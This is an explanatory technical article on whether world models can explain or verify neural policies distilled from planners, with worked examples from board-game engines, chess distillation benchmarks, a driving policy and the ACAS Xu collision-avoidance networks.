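# Explaining learned policies by the world models they were distilled from

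## What is a policy distilled from a world model, and what would it mean to explain it?

A computer program can choose its actions by planning, which means predicting where each available action would lead and picking the one with the best result. It can also use a trained neural network that turns a description of the situation directly into an action. The network is faster, so engineers often train one to imitate a planner. They run the planner on a great many situations, record its choices, and train the network to reproduce them. An inspector can at least consult the explicit model of the world behind the planner's choices, but the network's choices come from thousands or millions of numerical weights. We need a few definitions before we can properly ask whether the world model can still be used to check the network and explain what it does.

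In the narrow sense used here, a *world model* is anything that predicts what follows from each action in each situation. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *World Models*, write it as a probability distribution, p(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action), where the state is a summary of whatever matters for predicting the future. A programmer can write such a model by hand, as with the rules of a board game, or a network can learn it from data. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, trace the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings in their minds, and find no consensus today on what a world model is or what it should predict. Their own definition covers only the physical world, which would exclude board games.

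A world model predicts the next state but does not choose actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates this prediction from the selection of an action in view of a goal. A *planner* chooses an action by computing its consequences in a world model at the time of decision, often through *tree search*, which explores a branching set of possible future moves and compares where they lead. A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network in this field, that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. *Distillation* means training a policy to reproduce the results of planning or inference over a world model. The resulting *cached policy* acts on the stored results of earlier planning without consulting the world model again.

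### Four routes from model to policy

A network can imitate a table of scores that a planner has computed in advance for every action in every situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) uses this method for a system that warns drones away from other aircraft. A network can also imitate tree search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a network that learned the board game Hex this way, and AlphaZero's networks learned chess this way too. A policy can also learn by trial and error entirely inside a learned world model, as *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) shows with Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft. Or, by *amortized inference*, a network can train once to give quick approximate answers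 to probability questions that would otherwise each need a long computation, such as "given that things went well, which action was probably taken here?"

Each of these routes gives the student network results without the steps that led to them. The Hex search ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. In the better of the two versions that Anthony and colleagues tried, the network received only the share of those simulations that had gone through each available move, a list of numbers that takes up well under a kilobyte. The list does not record which reply refuted which tempting move. Dreamer 4's policy receives even less. The world model generates an imagined stretch of play, a learned reward model scores it, and the policy update uses only whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. A score table provides more, because it has a number for every action, but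 each number averages over chains of events that the table does not record. Training therefore allows the network to learn any internal rule that reproduces the results.

Dreamer 4 fits this group slightly awkwardly because its policy doesn't learn from a planner. Zidan and colleagues still count this kind of training as planning in advance, since the policy comes to encode the outcome of many imagined futures and runs no search when it acts. Asking whether such a policy agrees with "the planner" therefore means asking whether it chooses what a planner would have chosen using the same world model. The policy is a small output stage attached to the world model's own network, so it uses the model's internal description of the scene, even though it no longer simulates what happens next.

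Memory can be one reason to replace a planner with a network. The full collision-avoidance table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a thinned version needed over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, whereas the network needs 2.4 megabytes. Speed is a more common reason. Anthony and colleagues put their tree search at orders of magnitude slower than evaluating the network. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) also points out that a search can find a strong action from one position but learns nothing that generalises to other positions, whereas a network does. Training in a world model also avoids practice in the real world, where Hafner and colleagues note that running a half-trained robot is often unsafe. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, from recorded data alone.

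### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's Conjecture post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives the best-known version of the contrast between planner and cached policy. Given a new situation *s*, a *direct* optimiser searches for the action *a* that maximises some value *Q*(*s*, *a*). An *amortised* optimiser did its optimising earlier, when training adjusted the parameters *φ* of a function *f* so that its outputs fit a dataset of situations and good solutions. It now needs only one evaluation of *f*(*s*; *φ*) for each new situation. The term comes from accounting, because the computation done in training is spread over every later use.

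*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier, more technical version of this idea. It starts from a reformulation in which choosing well means inferring a distribution over actions, assuming that the outcome is optimal. Iterative inference optimises that distribution afresh for each situation and mostly corresponds to planning. Amortised inference trains a single function to produce the distribution for every situation and mostly corresponds to ordinary policy learning. The iterative method maximises its objective for the current situation, while the amortised method maximises an average over the training data. A network can therefore do very well on its own objective and still perform poorly in a situation that was rare in the data. Even within the data, amortised estimates are in general worse than iterative ones,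 according to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021).

Millidge imagines both kinds of optimiser with unlimited computing power. A direct optimiser would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortised one would find the best possible account of its training data, which is quite different if the data are one-sided. He is mostly hopeful about what this means for safety, because a planner with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortised system tends to stay near what it learned. That seems right about wild new strategies, but staying near past behaviour is not very reassuring when the situation has changed and the behaviour should have changed with it. An amortised policy may also look like a direct optimiser on the training distribution and diverge from it without limit elsewhere, as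 noted in the discussion under *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, another writer's summary of the post.

People disagree about how sharply direct and amortised optimisation differ. The summary describes them as two ends of a spectrum. Commenters on the original post objected that a trained network might carry out something like a search internally. Millidge also raises this possibility, though he thinks it is difficult for networks with a fixed number of steps. Working systems explicitly combine the two. AlphaGo, the Go program, used networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and a tree search to choose a move.

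Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Control as Hybrid Inference*, combined a policy with planning in a way that let them observe how much each contributed. The policy supplies a first guess at a sequence of actions, and planning then refines it. In a simple test, an agent had to reach a corner by passing through a small hole in a wall. Early in training, the policy's guesses were so uncertain that planning almost entirely determined the outcome. By the end, planning barely changed the guesses. So the explanation "it did this because the planner compared the outcomes" would have been fair at the start of training and poor later, though the system's design had not changed.

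### A junction with two doors

Suppose an agent comes to a junction. The left door gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, so the average reward for going left is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The right door always gives 5. A planner with an accurate world model compares 4 with 5 and goes right. At other junctions in the same building, the left door always gives 10, so the planner goes left.

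Suppose we train a student network on the planner's choices, and every risky door in the training set happens to be painted red while every safe one is unpainted. The student learns the rule "red, go right; otherwise, go left", which matches the planner perfectly in training. This rule is a *shortcut* because it gives the planner's answer in training by relying on a feature that is not the planner's reason.

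| Left door | Value of left | Value of right | Planner | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, red (in training) | 4 | 5 | right | right |
| Safe, unpainted (in training) | 10 | 5 | left | left |
| Risky, unpainted (new) | 4 | 5 | right | left |
| Safe, red (new) | 10 | 5 | left | right |

Any number of new junctions from the same building would fail to reveal the student's mistakes, because paint and risk go together in all of them. The examiners need to test it on a risky door without paint or a safe door with it. At the unpainted risky door the student goes left, and its *regret*, the value lost as measured in the world model, is 5 − 4 = 1. At the safe red door its regret is 5, so by this measure the needless caution is the worse mistake. But regret is an average and can mislead here, because going left at the risky door carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 50.

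In the earlier example of the red risky door, where nothing seems to be wrong, saying that the world model "explains" the student's turn to the right could mean three claims of different strength.

The weakest is *agreement*, which means that the policy chooses the action the planner would choose, as it does at this door. Agreement is easy to count, but a count of matches treats all mismatches alike. Anthony and colleagues trained one Hex network on only the search's chosen move and another on the share of simulations given to each move. Their error rates in predicting the search's choice were nearly the same, 47.0% and 47.7%, yet the second network was stronger by about 50 points on the Elo scale used to rate players. Its training had penalised errors less where the moves were of similar strength and more where the choice mattered.

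*Justification* requires more, because the world model must show why the chosen action is good, whether or not the policy used that reason. Here it does, since 5 is more than 4. For a planner, this justification is also an honest account of how it chose, because it made the move by comparing 4 with 5. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, treats a planner's account of its decisions from its internal model as the most basic explanation of a plan, but adds that this helps only a listener who knows the model well. For the student, the justification need not describe how it chose, since the 4 and the 5 would justify the same turn to the right equally well if an agent had made it by tossing a coin.

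A *causal explanation* says what in the policy's own computation produced the action. In this case, the policy went right because the left door was red. "It went right because the left door was worth less" is not a causal explanation, even though the policy agrees with the planner and the world model justifies the move. We can test this by changing one thing at a time. If we cut the chance of loss from one in ten to one in twenty and keep the paint, the left door is now worth 7 and the planner switches to it, but the policy still goes right. If we strip the paint and keep the original odds, the policy switches to the left door and the planner still goes right.

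A defender of the world model could point out that the planner's comparison of 4 with 5 is part of the causal history of the student's turn, because the planner's choices trained the student. This explains why the student has a rule about red doors at all, but it does not make the student sensitive to the odds at the door in front of it. The training history helps predict what the policy will do next only to the extent that the comparison, or something equivalent, survives in the trained network.

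The same distinction arises for robot controllers that write out their reasoning before they move. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reserves the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for cases where the written steps mediate the action. Verifying this takes controlled interventions on those steps, and the paper considers mechanistic faithfulness generally impractical to train for directly, so it also uses a "behavioral" kind that observers can assess from the text alone. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how often a model's stated reason matched a reference label for the correct one. Reinforcement learning aimed at faithfulness raised the rate from 38% to 47%, but the paper cautions that even a match does not establish that the reason produced the decision. Looking inside the network can also mislead, because once the model has written its explanation, that text is part of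 what the network is processing, and a "reason" detected at that point may be a copy of the text.

These distinctions matter in practice because policies meet situations they were not trained on. An aviation authority that certifies a collision-avoidance network is responsible for encounters that nobody simulated. Proposals such as Scientist AI, which would have a network answer questions on behalf of an explicit world model, face the same demand. High agreement in tests lets us predict what the policy will do in similar situations, but a justification supports no prediction about the policy, because it is a fact about the doors. A justification can even do harm if people mistake it for the cause. If the building's owner is told that the student turns right "because the left door is worth less on average", the owner will assume that the student weighs risks and will see no reason to warn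 anyone before the painters come.

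## How much of the planner's skill survives in the policy?

How well a policy has learned the planner's choices is a separate question from whether the world model explains the policy. Board games allow the cleanest measurement because the rules are an exact world model and engineers can enter the same network in a tournament twice, once with its search and once without it. The difference between the two ratings shows how much of the planner's skill the network has not learned.

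### What the network learns to copy

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, combines a single network with a planner, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. The network, which has adjustable weights *θ*, takes in a position *s* and outputs a probability *p* for each move and a number *v* that estimates who will win. The planner is a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree from many short simulations. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move *a* with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*). *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)), where *P* is the probability the network gave the move and *N* is the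 number of simulations that have already taken it. The search therefore begins with moves the network favours and turns to others as the counts rise. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it and the result updates *Q* along the path.

After 1,600 simulations, the search turns its visit counts into probabilities *π*, with *π*(*a*) proportional to *N*(*s*, *a*)^(1/*τ*). If the temperature *τ* is 1, *π* is simply each move's share of the visits, and lower temperatures favour the most visited move. Visits of 800, 600 and 200 to three moves would give 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The program plays whole games against itself this way and records the result *z* as +1 or −1 from the viewpoint of the player to move. Training then adjusts *θ* to reduce the loss

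*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where the sum runs over the moves. The squared term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The sum, with its minus sign, is the *cross-entropy* between the search's probabilities and the network's, and it is the only term that passes the search's preferences to the policy. The last term discourages large weights to prevent overfitting, and *c* sets how strongly.

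As Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, cross-entropy equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *π* to *p*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, plus a quantity that the network cannot change. This divergence grows very large if the network gives almost no probability to a move that the search visited often, but grows much less if the network wastes a little probability on a bad move. So the network learns to give some probability to every serious candidate, which helps guide the next search but is less useful to a player who must choose a move without searching.

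### Playing without the search

Training moved a great deal of skill into the network, but search still added far more. At the end of training, Silver and colleagues entered the raw network in a tournament, where it played its most probable move each turn. It rated 3,055 Elo, while the full program, with five seconds of search per move, rated 5,185. On this scale a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, so a 2,130-point lead leaves the raw network practically no chance. Yet the raw network rated almost as high as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144), which used 176 graphics processors to search.

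In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to distil a planner from outside on a much larger scale. They built a dataset, ChessBench, by running Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move to estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labels for about 530 million positions and would have taken roughly 8,864 days without parallel computing. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters to predict these labels. To play, the network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without working through the opponent's replies.

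The largest network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because humans resign lost games that programs play on, programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings are poorly calibrated against each other. The planner, Stockfish, also contributed to the 2895 rating. When the network scored its top five moves all above 99%, the bot checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's scores were also above 99%, played Stockfish's top move.

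It needed this help because it played indecisively in won positions. The labels gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so a mate in three scored no better than a mate in five, and the network could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. A larger network trained on the same labels would have the same problem. The network also could not detect draws by repetition, because its input showed only the current board. The tactical blunders are better evidence about distillation itself. Strong players who reviewed the games found that the network tended to play enterprising sacrifices, some of them unsound, and that in most of its losses to programs a single refuted blunder decided the game. The smallest network's rating also fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces but hardly changes the rules that a search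 relies on.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, with and without search. The chess ratings below come from their tournament.

| System | Network alone | Planner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
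| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish) | 412 |

The Go figures are on a different scale, and the searches had different budgets, so the differences are only a rough guide. Still, every planner is well ahead of its network. Ruoss and colleagues call perfect distillation "beyond reach" because of this gap, but they don't prove that it is impossible. Larger networks did better throughout, but adding layers at a fixed size stopped helping at around 16. They leave open whether more scale would close the gap or a new design is needed.

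A new design has since closed some of the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games in which Leela's search used 600 simulations per move. The network treats each square as a separate unit and adapts to how pieces move. When it played its most probable move, it rated 2374 and used less than 2% of the computation of the largest ChessBench network, which rated 2299. Evaluating the position after each legal move and picking the best raised its rating to 2466.

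Miłosz and colleagues suspected that imitation was part of the problem. A move that wins only if an exact sequence follows may be bad for a player who can't calculate that sequence, so the move the search selects is not always right for a network playing without search. They trained a released Chessformer network further on games against itself without search, rewarding good results directly. The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo, and they warn that this figure is probably inflated because they picked the best of many versions. The run lasted only about 2,000 training steps, but it gives little reason to think that imitation was keeping the network from playing much better.

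These ratings depend on how they were measured. In *CHSM8* (2026), the 136-million-parameter ChessBench network was rated 2584 in matches against Stockfish and the 270-million one 2505, the reverse of their original order. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports a rating above 2600 for a Lichess bot that uses only Leela's policy network, in which researchers have found signs of internal look-ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 list of full engines with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. That list uses a different scale, so subtracting 2895 from 3652 would not measure what distillation lost.

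### Endings with known answers

Ratings compare imperfect players with each other, but in chess positions with up to seven pieces, moves can be checked against perfect play. An *endgame tablebase* lists the result of perfect play from each such position and the moves that preserve it. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela on all the three- and four-piece positions where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

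In positions with three pieces, the strong network made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions without search and none with a search of 400 simulations. The table gives the error rates for four pieces, calculated from the reported counts.

| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2.06 million | 0.150% | 0.0018% |
| Queen against rook | 1.58 million | 0.254% | 0.0029% |
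| Rook against rook | 2.43 million | 0.010% | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4.73 million | 0.441% | 0.0089% |
| Pawn against queen | 4.32 million | 0.142% | 0.0003% |
| Pawn against rook | 5.51 million | 0.240% | 0.0036% |
| All six | 20.63 million | 0.231% | 0.0035% |

The network made mistakes in about one in 430 positions without search and about one in 29,000 with it. Haque and colleagues ran the same test on a weak network from early in Leela's training. It made mistakes in 10.0% of four-piece positions without search and 0.83% with it. So the well-trained network without search made fewer mistakes than the poorly trained one with 400 simulations per move. At least in these simple endings, a good policy can replace quite a lot of planning.

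The remaining mistakes were concentrated in certain kinds of position. Haque and colleagues sorted positions by *decision depth*. In a won position, this is the number of single moves to checkmate. In a drawn position, it is the number of single moves to checkmate after the losing mistake that delays checkmate longest. In the queen-against-rook ending, which they studied most closely, the network's error rate was higher at depths with few positions. This suggests that the network does worst on situations it rarely met in training, but they had not confirmed this by counting how often each depth occurred in the training games. The search corrected all the network's mistakes at shallow depths and made its own mistakes only at greater depths. Only 3.4% of positions in this ending are draws, and the network got about 2% of them wrong, compared with 0.15% of the wins.

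Search did not always improve the choice. In one position the network ranked a winning pawn advance first, but the search chose a drawing king move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the pawn advance only from about 2,700. Scoring the network by its agreement with the 1,600-simulation planner would therefore count its correct move as an error. In another position the network's move was wrong, and so was the search's until about 12,000 simulations, because the search relies on the network's evaluations and can share its errors.

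These error rates need careful interpretation because the test gives equal weight to every legal position, including strange ones that rarely arise in play. It also doesn't penalize wasted time, so a network that made no progress in a won position but never lost the win would get a perfect score.

### Agreement, divergence, regret and strength

The earlier example, in which the search gave three moves 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 of its visits, shows how far the measures can differ. Suppose the search also estimates the moves' chances of winning at 0.60, 0.59 and 0.45. Three students learn from the search, and each plays its most probable move.

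| Student's probabilities | Agrees with planner? | Divergence | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | yes | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.375, 0.50, 0.125 | no | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | no | 0.43 | 0.15 |

Agreement scores the last two students as equally wrong, though one gives up 1 percentage point of win probability and the other gives up 15. Divergence ranks the overconfident student last, even though it plays the best move. Regret ranks the students in the order that matters for a single decision, but it is only as accurate as the values used to compute it, and outside the tablebases those come from another fallible search.

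Full agreement is not a sensible target for these networks. Monroe and colleagues note that the highest possible accuracy is well under 100%, because Leela's self-play is partly random and many positions have several best moves. In one of Ruoss and colleagues' smaller experiments, a network chose Stockfish's top move in only 63.0% of test positions yet solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles. A second network, trained only on which move was best and not on the scores of the others, still matched Stockfish 56.7% of the time, but it solved only 65.7% of the puzzles and was 492 Elo weaker in a tournament. About half of that gap remained when both networks had the same number of training examples. Ruoss and colleagues think the missing scores explain most of it, which fits the earlier finding that Hex networks learned more from the search's visit shares than from its chosen move.

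Puzzle accuracy can also be a misleading measure of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the best in the study, but its playing strength dropped by 258 Elo. Most positions in a real game contain no hidden winning move, and a network trained only on puzzles may well play as if every position had one.

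Regret in individual situations is the most informative of these measures for checking a policy against its world model, provided that the examiner looks at the worst cases as well as the average. Playing strength can't show where a mistake happened, but it does reflect the mistake's consequences.

### Small errors over many steps

A policy that departs from its planner once can end up in a situation that the planner would never have reached. Its training may contain nothing similar, so another mistake becomes more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded the resulting loss in 2010. If a task has *T* steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the planner's choice with average probability *ε* in the situations the planner visits, then the policy's expected total loss is at most *T*²*ε* higher than the planner's.

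The expected number of departures along the expert's path is *Tε*, and each can spoil at most *T* steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most *T*²*ε*. With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the imitator departs from the path in at most one run out of ten, on average, and the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 spoiled steps per run. That is a hundred times the 0.1 we would expect if each departure spoiled only the step on which it happened. The bound is reached if all the departures come at the first step and the imitator never recovers, so that one run in ten loses all 100 steps. Departures spread evenly over the run would spoil about 5 steps per run on average. If the imitator always got back on course within five steps, the average would be no more than about 0.5. The error rate on the expert's own path doesn't show which of these cases applies.

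Chess networks face both parts of this problem. Miłosz and colleagues note that the training games come from players that use search, while a network without search reaches different positions. A single blunder can also decide a game, and Ruoss and colleagues found that the small chances of a mistake add up when their network plays indecisively. If the four-piece error rate of 0.231% held for every move of a thirty-move ending, the network would make at least one result-changing error in about 7% of endings.

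Long sequences, where the planner has to look furthest ahead, are also harder for the network at each step. The Chessformer network solves 99.9% of puzzles with a mate in one, 92.6% with a mate in three and 58.0% with a mate in five, where every move must keep the forced mate. If each of the five moves were as easy as a mate in one, the network would solve 99.7% of the mates in five. A correct first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four, which the network solves 77.2% of the time, so it probably finds that first move only about three times in four.

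### A driving policy without its world model

Outside games, *WPT* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), short for World-to-Policy Transfer, directly compares a teacher that uses a world model while driving with a student that doesn't. The teacher proposes several paths for a car. A world model predicts how the scene will develop, and a learned reward model scores each path by its likeness to human driving and by qualities such as safety and progress. The student proposes a single path. In training, it learns to match the teacher's internal planning vectors and to earn a similar reward score. It then runs without the teacher or the world model, and plans in 64 milliseconds instead of the teacher's 312.

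The first test used nuScenes, a collection of recordings of real driving, so the planned path doesn't affect what the car sees next. The collision rate was 0.11% for the teacher, 0.24% for the student, and 1.06% for a baseline with the student's design but none of this training. One second ahead, the student and teacher were about equal, at 0.14% and 0.16%. Three seconds ahead, where foresight matters most, the student's rate was 0.42% and the teacher's was 0.10%.

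In Bench2Drive, a simulator with 220 test routes, the car has to live with the results of its own decisions.

| Policy | Average distance from recorded path | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 m | 65.23 | 34.10% |
| Student | 0.75 m | 72.61 | 45.45% |
| Teacher | 0.76 m | 79.23 | 54.54% |

The student stays about as close to the recorded path as its teacher does, but in the simulator it fails on about 20 more of the 220 routes. Jiang and colleagues write that the student keeps most of the teacher's gains. That is fair for the collision rate on recordings, where it keeps 86% of the teacher's improvement over the baseline, but in the simulator it keeps only a little over half.

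The student's performance also depends on what it copies. When it learned only to match the teacher's planning vectors, its average distance from the recorded paths in nuScenes fell from 0.88 to 0.69 metres, but its collision rate fell only from 1.06% to 0.86%. Adding the part of the reward that measures likeness to human driving reduced the distance only slightly further, to 0.68 metres, but cut the collision rate to 0.25%.

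## Can the world model show that the policy is safe?

Collision rates from recorded drives or a few hundred simulated routes are averages over situations that somebody chose. A proof that no encounter within the system's intended range ends in a collision would be much stronger. A world model can in principle make such a proof possible, because whether two aircraft collide depends only on what the network advises and how the aircraft move, and an inspector can work out both without knowing why the network gives its advice. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones from the first section, has become a popular test case for these proofs.

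### From a decision process to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu first wrote a *Markov decision process*, a world model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A state consists of the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Every second the system issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action, and the other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

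The designers solved the process by *dynamic programming*, which computes the score of an action from the scores of the states that can follow it. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the update, known as the Bellman equation, as

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

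Here *R* is the immediate reward, which includes penalties for near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. *T* is the probability of reaching state *s*′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the next advisory *a*′. The discount factor *γ* gives later rewards less weight. Every score starts at zero, and the computer repeats the update until the scores barely change.

Suppose that in the next second the intruder will fly straight with probability 0.5, turn towards the drone with probability 0.25, or turn away with probability 0.25. If the drone does nothing, the best scores available afterwards are 0, −40 and 0 respectively. With *γ* = 1, doing nothing therefore scores 0.25 × (−40) = −10. A weak right turn incurs a penalty of 1 for the alert and leads to best scores of −1, −4 and −1, so it scores −1 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.25 = −2.75. The planner chooses the turn because it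 has the higher score. The table stores only the two totals, −10 and −2.75.

The thinned table covers 120 million states and holds 600 million scores. Julian and colleagues first compressed it into a single network with about 600,000 weights. They penalised errors more heavily when those errors could change which advisory ranked first. With an ordinary squared error, the network kept the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time, compared with 90–94% with the weighted error. The network's choice differed from the table's in 2.02% of all states, which probably understates the disagreement where a turn is needed.

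The designers then simulated 1.5 million encounters with noisy sensors and counted *near mid-air collisions*, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The network had 1.27 per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.55. Julian and colleagues think the network did better because it varies smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the scores of the nearest one.

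But the network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small networks of about 11,000 weights each, one for every combination of previous advisory and time bracket. They compared these networks with an updated table in 10 million encounters.

| System | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 2.70% |
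| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 4.75% |
| Sharp penalty handled separately | 1.564 | 4.35% |
| Trained with in-flight adjustments | 1.451 | 3.14% |

The first version of the networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. The designers plotted the scores of both side by side and found one cause. The table penalises "clear of conflict" when an alert is already under way and the aircraft would still pass within 4,000 feet of each other on their present courses. This penalty starts and stops abruptly, and the smooth networks had blurred it. The designers removed it from the training data and added it back by formula in flight. The system also adjusts the table's scores during flight, and the designers found that the networks exaggerated the gaps between scores so much that these adjustments rarely changed the advice. Having the planner's scores as well as its choices helped the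 designers identify specific faults in the policy, whereas a collision count would only have shown that something was wrong.

Their claim that the final networks perform about as well as the table seems fair. The networks' near-collision rate is slightly lower, at about 1,450 in 10 million encounters against 1,470 for the table, but this difference could easily be chance and doesn't show that the networks are safer. Even with an equal average, the networks could do much worse in some encounters.

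### Proofs about one piece of advice

*Open-loop* verification proves that a statement about a network's output holds for every input in a region. Guy Katz and colleagues published a tool for this, Reluplex, in 2017 and applied it to prototype ACAS Xu networks. One statement they checked was that the network advises a turn when an intruding aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Each hidden unit in these networks computes max(0, *x*), so it either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is a set of linear equations, and the simplex algorithm can determine whether any input in the region violates the statement. A network with six layers of 50 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of zeros, too many to check one by one. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm to search for a violation without listing every pattern. If no violation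 exists, Reluplex proves the statement for every input in the region.

At the junction with two doors, we can use the world model to work out what to prove about the student. If the chance of loss is *p*, the left door is worth 10 − 60*p*, which is less than the right door's value of 5 whenever *p* is above 1/12. The student should therefore go right for every such *p*, regardless of the paint. A verifier would find that the student doesn't always do this and return a counterexample, such as an unpainted door with *p* = 0.1.

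The statements about ACAS Xu came from human intuition instead, and Julian and Kochenderfer describe them as sanity checks. The aircraft may still collide even if all the statements hold, because a sensible turn can be followed by a bad one a few seconds later. *Closed-loop* verification combines the network with the equations of motion and checks whether any complete flight can reach a collision.

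### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove closed-loop safety for 45 prototype networks. They assumed that sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real encounters are harder, so a system that fails under these assumptions has a serious problem.

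They also round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. This makes the network behave like a large lookup table again, and it means that a computer can check every case by running the network on each grid cell. The analysis then goes backwards in time:

1. Cover all the possible collisions with small blocks. Bak and Tran place the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divide up the drone's possible positions within 500 feet. Their coarsest grid has 4 blocks of position, 11 of drone speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of heading. With five possible last advisories and two cases for altitude (already level, or converging), this makes 1,267,200 blocks.
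2. Go back one second from each block. The last advisory fixes the drone's turn rate, so the equations of motion are linear and can run in reverse to give the exact set of earlier states.
3. Run the network on every grid cell that overlaps those earlier states, once for each advisory that could have come before. Discard the cells where the network gives different advice from the advisory assumed in step 2, because no flight could have continued that way.
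4. Repeat from the remaining cells. If none remain, no flight of the rounded system ends in this block. If a remaining cell lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete flight from a valid start to a collision.
5. Replay the flight from that start without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the original networks are unsafe. If they don't, halve one of the grid sizes and search again.

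Bak and Tran prove that this refinement eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one. In practice it usually found a collision within a minute, and they describe four collisions.

| Drone speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final distance (ft) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. |
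| 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The drone was already clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. |
| 964 | 1,198 | 499 | The networks kept advising a right turn in the last few seconds. |
| 111 | 390 | under 500 | After more than two minutes, the advice switched from weak left to strong right just before the collision. |

The third case barely counts as a near-collision. The second is the most worrying because the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the drone had flown straight, given the starting positions and speeds in Bak and Tran's trace. A system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

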